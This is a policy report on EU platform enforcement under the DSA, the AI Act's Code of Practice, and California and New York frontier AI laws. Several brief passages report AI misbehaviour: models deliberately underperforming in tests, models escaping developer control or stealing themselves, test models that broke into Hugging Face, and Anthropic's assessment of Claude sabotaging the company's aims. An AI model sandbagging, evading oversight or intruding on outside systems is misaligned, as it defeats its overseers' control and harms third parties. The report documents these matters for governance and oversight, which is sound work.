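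The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report on 1 July 2026, covering 25 services. This time it grouped some mitigations by type of service, such as marketplaces and search engines. It included risks that companies had missed if several independent experts had corroborated them. It also said that companies whose business depends on keeping users engaged may make design choices that worsen the risks, which is close to what outside critics had argued.

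But the Board again refused to call any measure a good or best practice, and warned readers not to treat the report as guidance on Articles 34 and 35. To illustrate the risk of illegal products, it quoted Temu's 2025 assessment, where the company cited traders outside the EU who may not know EU law. The Commission had fined Temu five weeks earlier for its inadequate 2024 assessment, but the Board did not say whether the newer one was better.

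The Board has some reason to be cautious. The Commission both chairs it and brings cases against companies, and a company could cite the Board's praise of a safeguard in its own defence. But the law requires the Board's reports to include best practices, and the Board expects to identify some in future editions, as regulators gain experience.

### From information requests to fines

A case usually begins with a request for information. The Commission may then open formal proceedings and later issue preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach. The company can inspect the evidence and reply. The Commission may end the case by making the company's commitments legally binding, or by deciding that the company broke the law, in which case it can also impose a fine. After a decision that the company broke the law, the company submits an action plan, the Board has a month to give its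 opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide whether to accept the plan.

In 2024 the European Commission sent about 100 requests for information, opened nine formal proceedings and hired 51 people to work on the DSA, according to Euronews (2025). By 6 November 2026 it had opened proceedings against 13 of the 29 services it had ever designated, according to its own dated list of enforcement steps. None of Google's five services is among the 13, although YouTube has received five requests for information. The Commission has published no verdict on Google's assessments, so the absence of proceedings doesn't mean that it approves of them.

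The cases have moved slowly. On 26 November 2025, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* asked why the Commission had not yet sanctioned anyone. It pointed to the law's complexity and considered whether geopolitics also played a part. Nine days later, the Commission fined X €120 million, almost two years after opening proceedings against the company.

*The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives three grounds for that fine, none of which concerned risk assessment. Anyone could get X's blue tick without proving who they were, which the Commission considered deceptive. X's advertising archive was not transparent enough, and X gave researchers too little access to public data. These breaches are fairly easy to demonstrate, since an official can search the archive or apply for a blue tick. By November 2026 the Commission had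 not decided the part of the case about X's management of systemic risks, which FTI had criticised in its audit.

The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board had doubted that some of the measures were sufficient, but that the Commission went ahead after X clarified them. The Board's opinion therefore does not bind the Commission, even after a company has broken the law.

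The main cases about assessing or reducing systemic risks had reached the following stages by late November 2026:

| Service | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | Illegal products | €200 million fine for its assessment, May 2026; preliminary finding on its mitigations, November 2026 |
| AliExpress | Illegal products | €550 million fine for its assessment and mitigations, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
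| Four pornography sites | Children's access | Preliminary findings, March 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Users under 13 | Preliminary findings, April 2026 |
| X | The chatbot Grok; recommender systems | Investigation opened January 2026 |
| Shein | Illegal products; addictive design; recommender systems | Proceedings opened February 2026 |

### The Temu decision

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace with about 75 million monthly users in the EU, was the first company to receive a fine for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), its 2024 assessment had three faults:

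- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and product tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often people in the EU were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its own design could spread such products, through its recommender systems and through influencers who promote its goods.

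To check Temu's estimate, the Commission hired an independent testing organisation to buy products as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, because they contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs officers and market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of goods on sale, also recorded high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

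The Commission's announcement gives no percentages or sample sizes. The testers chose particular kinds of product, and customs officers may mostly open parcels they already suspect, so neither source shows what share of all goods on Temu is illegal. But the Commission only had to show that Temu's estimate was too low, and widespread failures in two separate sets of evidence support that conclusion well.

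The Commission compared a company's conclusion about a risk with measurements of the risk itself, a substantive review that auditors had mostly avoided. This approach suits product safety unusually well because a laboratory can test whether a charger is safe, and the law sets limits for chemicals in toys. There is no similar test for a platform's effect on civic discourse. This difference probably helps explain why the first two fines over risk assessments went to marketplaces.

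The Commission does not list an audit report among the evidence for its decision, and Temu had not published one by December 2025. Consumer groups played a larger part. According to *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, the group complained to the Commission in 2024, while some of its members and other groups sent the same complaint to national authorities. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the complaints helped trigger the investigation. In February 2025, BEUC published tests of toys sold on Temu. Some contained phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, at up to 240 times the legal limit. Those results came too late for Temu's 2024 assessment, but Temu could have ordered similar tests itself.

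The finding about influencers may affect other companies. Temu pays commissions to people who bring in sales through their posts, often on other services. Catalina Goanta, a law scholar at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never before recognised influencer marketing as a factor in the spread of illegal content under Article 34. Goanta argues that a marketplace's assessment must cover what its promoters do on other services. Most assessments cover only the company's own service, so this would slightly widen their view of systemic risk.

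Temu called the fine disproportionate, arguing that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect later improvements to its systems. The argument has some merit, because Temu had not done an assessment before 2024 and the Board had not yet published even a list of common risks. But Article 34 concerns risks that stem from a company's own service, so Temu hardly needed guidance to know that it should examine its own marketplace. The Commission also took into account an interim assessment from 2025.

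When Loyens & Loeff reviewed the case in June 2026, Temu was considering an appeal but had not announced one. Press reports on its action plan in October do not mention an appeal.

The decision also changes companies' incentives when they write these reports. Companies write defensively partly because a candid assessment can help their opponents in court. Until May 2026, no company had paid a fine for understating a risk. Now understating a risk is legally dangerous too, at least where the Commission can test the company's claims.

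### Temu's action plan and the second case

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | BEUC complains; the Commission designates Temu on 31 May |
| 28 June and 11 October 2024 | The Commission requests information |
| 31 October 2024 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 28 July 2025 | The Commission issues preliminary findings on the risk assessment |
| 28 May 2026 | The Commission fines Temu €200 million |
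| 28 August 2026 | Deadline for Temu's action plan |
| 26 October 2026 | The Commission accepts the plan |
| 17 November 2026 | The Commission preliminarily finds Temu's mitigations inadequate |
| Late February 2027 | Four-month deadline under the action plan |

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures in the plan. Temu will analyse the risks of its own marketplace and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce them. It will also examine the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommender systems, and how sellers manipulate its features to promote illegal goods. The article does not mention influencers, although Goanta had seen the plan as a chance to address them.

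Temu must also produce an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November 2026, roughly the period since the fine. The Brussels Times reports that Temu has four months to produce it, while EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to carry out the plan. The difference may matter little, because the plan is mostly to do a better assessment. A Temu spokesperson said the company had already changed its approach since 2024.

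All five measures are about understanding the risk. The fine covered only Article 34, so it did not settle whether Temu was doing enough to keep dangerous products off its marketplace. On 17 November, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission provisionally found that it was not. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers.

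The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that sellers have to submit test reports for very few of the products on Temu, and that the company often leaves those reports unchecked. Temu classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical inspection. Its moderators mainly check listings against Temu's own terms, which may not reveal whether a product is safe. The number of moderators has also not kept up with the growth in listings. Sellers can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends any of their stores, and if it closes one, they can keep trading through others.

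These findings show why a good assessment is not enough. Temu identified toys as high-risk, as Article 34 requires, but the Commission says Temu then failed to inspect them accordingly. Temu can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a second fine.

The Commission had not yet decided the other parts of the investigation, on addictive design, recommender systems and researchers' access to data, when it imposed the first fine. Consumer law has already dealt with some of the same design features. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) records that on 26 November national authorities accepted Temu's promise to stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" to enter the marketplace. Temu also agreed to end fake discounts and messages such as "almost sold out" that pressure people to buy. That case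 took two years as well, so consumer law was not much faster, but the authorities could object to specific practices without having to judge how well Temu had assessed them.

### AliExpress

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine under the DSA so far and the first for inadequate mitigations as well as a poor assessment. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) sets out the findings.

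AliExpress had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and had overestimated how well its detection systems worked. It measured its moderation with a single figure, which did not show how well it kept illegal products from appearing or returning in a similar form. Outside critics had made the same complaint about other platforms' statistics. The Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products to customers before removing them.

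AliExpress's mitigations worked less well in practice than they appeared to on paper. Some illegal products stayed online for weeks after its system had detected them. The company had penalties for traders who sold such products, but their stores remained open. It required proof that sellers had permission to use a brand, but too few employees worked on this and traders evaded the requirement. Traders also put products in the wrong category to qualify for weaker checks. An audit that only confirmed that these policies existed would have missed most of these failures. KPMG, the company's first auditor, had given no conclusion on its management of systemic risks.

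In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments that AliExpress had offered in an attempt to settle, on matters such as advertising and the tracing of traders. Under these commitments, AliExpress reports regularly to an independent trustee, according to the announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The commitments closed part of the case, but the Commission issued preliminary findings on risk assessment and mitigation the same day it accepted them. According to Jahangir, the Commission later found that the commitments it had accepted lacked measurable targets and external verification, even though they provided for a trustee.

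AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, argued that the Commission had not given enough weight to the company's existing framework and recent improvements, and said it was considering its options (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The Commission did count the novelty of the DSA in the company's favour, so later fines for similar faults may be larger.

The Commission took 28 months from opening proceedings to reach a decision on AliExpress's 2023 and 2024 assessments. The company had to complete another assessment in 2025, before it learned the final decision. Its action plan was due on 20 October 2026, and by 6 November the Commission had not announced a decision on the plan.

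### Children and addictive design

In the cases about children and addictive design, the Commission has reached only preliminary conclusions. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It concluded that TikTok had neither adequately identified the resulting risks nor taken proportionate measures against them. TikTok has said it will contest the findings. In April the Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram, and had failed to keep them out or remove those who got in.

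The Commission's list shows further preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July and against TikTok on 24 July and 6 November, but does not give their subjects. The Meta finding probably concerns addictive design on Instagram, which PPC Land mentions in its account of the AliExpress fine.

In March 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against four pornography sites that let visitors enter by declaring that they were adults. It did not consider this, or the sites' content warnings, an effective way to keep children out. Stripchat, one of the four, had received positive conclusions from its auditor on every duty in the second round. If the Commission confirms its findings, it will have contradicted an auditor about whether a safeguard works, as it already has over X's advertising archive.

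The TikTok case is harder than one about an age gate, which an official can test by clicking through it, because the Commission must defend a judgment about how much use is compulsive and to what extent the app's design causes it. The Commission opened its first proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and had not reached a final decision on addictive design by November 2026.

### Grok and ChatGPT

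On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, and into X's recommender systems. The main question about Grok is whether X properly assessed the risks of adding it. Auditors had not rigorously tested whether platforms met their duty to assess major new features before launch. EY, for example, had relied largely on explanations from YouTube's managers.

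According to the Board's second report, people can use generative AI features to harm children, and sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some platforms. A yearly assessment could easily come too late for such a feature, because users may cause serious harm within days of its launch.

By 6 November 2026, more than nine months after the Grok investigation opened, the Commission's list showed no preliminary findings, commitments or decision. The Commission has acted faster over a new feature before. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders during an investigation. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and the Commission accepted binding commitments that August. Because TikTok made these concessions, the Commission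 never had to decide whether the company had assessed the risks properly.

The Commission has since applied the DSA to a chatbot directly. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine. OpenAI must therefore complete its first DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT around the end of December 2026.

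## What must frontier AI developers assess, and who checks?

OpenAI's first DSA assessment will cover ChatGPT as a service. A separate EU law, the AI Act, regulates the models that such services use. Since 2 August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the year in between gave developers time to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

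Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition excludes some serious harms. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions but much weaker models do the same, its developer can argue that the risk is not systemic.

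The EU AI Act's *Article 55* imposes four duties on the developer of such a model:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

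The article sets no maximum level of risk and does not require an audit. Until the EU publishes a technical standard, a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The Code of Practice came out in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over eleven months, and more than 1,000 people from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments took part (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the law, but it shows how the Commission is likely to read the law. DSA audits have no equivalent shared standard.

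### Working through the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. It sets out a process that begins while the developer is still building the model. For example, a company might use this process to assess whether its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit risk for all its models. For biological weapons, the framework must define tiers of capability and describe in broad terms the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company sends the full text to the AI Office within five business days of final approval. At least once a year, the company must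 check whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must treat four risks as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents, including help that makes an attack much easier;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
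- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also consider other dangers, such as risks to privacy, mental health or democracy, and decide whether they meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Platforms must assess all of a similar set of risks under the DSA, whereas an AI developer can conclude that these risks are not systemic. The developer then writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, such as a novice asking the model for laboratory advice over several weeks.

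To analyze a risk, the developer collects outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical", so the developer has about as much freedom in scoring as X or Google had.

The rules on testing are much stricter than anything in the DSA. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. To the extent that their decision depends on safeguards, developers must test those too, including against people trying to get round them.

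An AI company can also run a version of its model with few or no safeguards and compare the results, whereas Google could only imagine YouTube without moderation. The Code requires developers to include such a comparison in their report to the AI Office. The comparison gives the estimate of inherent risk some basis in measurement, though it won't show how many people would attempt an attack.

The company itself then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify its criteria in advance and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

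This is a stronger promise than anything in the DSA, where a platform with a high residual risk can keep operating while it works on mitigations. But the Code does not define how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Companies set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, so a company that sets its tiers high enough will seldom have to stop.

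The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Its requirements for preventing theft are more specific. Security must withstand at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also protect against insiders, including the AI model itself.

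### Reports to the AI Office

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report. The report must state why the risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must include all the test results needed to understand the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. EY had to ask YouTube for records that would let an auditor reproduce a rating, but the AI Office should receive some similar material without asking.

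The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the developer immediately sends its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it may still be reading those reasons after the public has started using the model. With some exceptions, the developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also redo the assessment before releasing a new version if the changes undermine the original reasoning.

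Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

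The company files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The DSA's yearly cycle has no comparable system for reporting harm as it happens.

The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. One way to comply is to make monitoring risk the job of a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. Platforms waited years for similar general guidance on their assessments.

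### When outsiders must test the model

Both the developer's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The developer can omit the outside evaluation in two situations.

The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference may materially increase the risk. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But the company does the comparison itself and may disregard minor gains in capability. Once the company has assessed the new model and reported to the AI Office, that model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could therefore go without outside testing,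 although the company would still have to look for reasons to think the risk had grown.

The second is when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to proceed. The company judges who is qualified, so it could avoid outside evaluation by setting requirements that no available evaluator meets. It must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object.

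Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, which must give them enough access, time and computing power. The developer chooses its evaluators, as platforms choose their auditors. But DSA auditors have mostly reviewed processes, while AI evaluators test what a model can do. These tests are substantive but narrow. An evaluator might find that a model helps novices with virology without seeing whether the developer followed its own framework. Under the Code, developers need only get external assurance "as appropriate" on whether they followed it.

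After release, other independent evaluators should get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the public sees, and who signed

The Code requires much less publication than the DSA. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and need not publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. Outside critics found the platforms' reports thin, but the DSA did require platforms to publish them.

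OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, were among the first to commit to the Code. By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

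### The Commission's powers and first requests

The Act lets the European Commission request information (Article 91), test models (*Article 92*), request corrective measures (*Article 93*) and impose fines (*Article 101*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but the Commission's powers took effect on time.

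The AI Office can test a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough. It can demand access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission also hired outside testers in the Temu case, but for AI models the law explicitly provides for testing and requires the company to cooperate.

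The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would do little about copies people have already downloaded. It can ask for mitigations if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so the AI Office has to be good at testing before it can use this power.

Intentional or negligent breaches can bring fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is half the DSA's maximum. Refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for measures and giving misleading information are separate grounds for a fine. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

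How well the AI Office can use these powers depends heavily on its staff. In 2025, before enforcement began, Soder and Prović named technical expertise as the office's first challenge. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

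Sources disagree about when the first formal requests for information were sent. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August 2026. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), gives 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had already been sent that week.

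Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A separate set of questions, about safety, went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Virkkunen did not name any of these developers. 虎嗅网 instead states that more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received questions about systemic risk.

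The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These are sensible places to start, because a company can write a convincing framework and still give evaluators only a week of access, or access to the wrong version of the model.

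The requests followed security incidents over the summer. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

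### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law covers roughly three of the Code's four risks and leaves out manipulation.

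The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

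SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a demanding framework, so a cautious developer that makes detailed promises takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The DSA creates a similar incentive by letting companies supply the benchmarks for their audits.

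New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. RAISE sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

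Companies can probably use much of the same paperwork across jurisdictions. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53.

The federal government may still interfere with the two state laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute overriding these two laws.

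| | DSA | AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company interprets broad duties and supplies audit benchmarks | Independent experts wrote the process; the developer sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer, in its published framework | The developer, in its published framework |
| Who checks? | A yearly auditor; the Commission | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office | The attorney general; no compulsory audit | A new state office and the attorney general; no compulsory audit |
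| Who pays? | The company pays its auditor | The developer funds its own tests and resources outside evaluators | The developer funds its own assessment | The developer funds its own assessment |
| What is public? | Assessment results, mitigations and audit reports, with cuts | Summaries, where necessary for managing risk | The framework and a report on each new frontier model, with cuts | Much the same as in California |
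| Maximum penalty | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A single $1 million penalty would hardly affect such a company, although penalties for multiple violations can add up and a lawsuit could make embarrassing documents public.

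### Which models the rules reach

The EU, California and New York decide which models are risky enough to regulate partly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office uses 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk.

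Soder and Prović thought the EU's threshold covered too many models. The Code's drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to apply to between five and 15 developers at any time, but about 33 models had passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute by July 2025. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because one developer can have several of those models.

California's threshold has the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On those figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require a report when Anthropic released them. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had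 trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold, but its legal duty to have a framework covers only its frontier models.

The answer also depends on what counts as training. The EU AI Act's recitals include all computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes, as 虎嗅网 also notes. The law does not mention synthetic data. If Anthropic left some of these steps out of its count, a few of its models may be above the legal threshold after all. A company could also have a larger model write the training data for a smaller one, and the computation used to write that data would more clearly count in the EU than in California.

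Kaplan's statement matters less for the EU, because a model can use well under 10^26 operations and still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, as many of the Claude models may have done. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact. It can change the threshold without a new law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change the state's.

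Better training methods will make any fixed compute threshold less effective. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and in three years it would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 too. Regulators would then depend on measuring capability directly, which is harder and gives companies more to dispute.

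Another difficulty is that the AI Act may not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market. 虎嗅网 argues that this may exempt the models that caused the summer's incidents, since OpenAI was still testing them internally. Article 55 does refer to risks that stem from development, and the Code's signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer that has not signed could argue that its duties begin only at release.

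SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries. 虎嗅网 reports that an Illinois measure, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, explicitly covers development, and that state rules also control training indirectly through yearly third-party audits. The audits presumably come from the Illinois measure, because neither California nor New York requires them.

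## What do the first AI risk assessments show?

Developers send the Model Reports required by the EU Code to the AI Office, and the public sees summaries at most. Much of the public evidence about how developers assess themselves therefore comes from documents they wrote voluntarily.

In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its Claude models might act against the company's intentions and so contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that risk very low but not negligible. They described the report as practice for future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules. The evaluation organisation METR received unredacted drafts, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day as Anthropic's report. Anthropic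 published broader risk reports in February and August 2026.

OpenAI keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. Its older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says remains the foundation of its approach, includes practices that go beyond the law. The voluntary document does not depend on a compute threshold, which is an advantage now that some frontier models fall below California's. But the split makes it less certain which promises California's attorney general can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so a company could put its more cautious promises in another document. However, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

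Four developers have also let an outsider write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the Code.

### Grades for the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' frameworks share, such as plans to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, timetables for testing, and conditions for halting development. METR describes these features without scoring them.

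*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already present among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify a level of capability at which they would pause development.

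These grades apply only to what the companies wrote. A company can publish a careful framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never describes. The standard is also demanding, since it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of failures to learn from.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping eight promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, which would also score zero. Both studies came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, so they offer a baseline but can't show whether enforcement has helped.

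### One claim, from evidence to conclusion

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do research by itself could produce dangerous technology, including more capable models, faster than people can develop safeguards.

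| Step in the argument | Anthropic's evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do not think the model can replace researchers | An internal survey | Anthropic's summary of the answers |
| Tests of the model's research ability support this | Internal sets of AI research tasks | Anthropic's account of the results |
| Research has not sped up in a way that suggests automation | Internal monitoring | Anthropic's account of what it saw |
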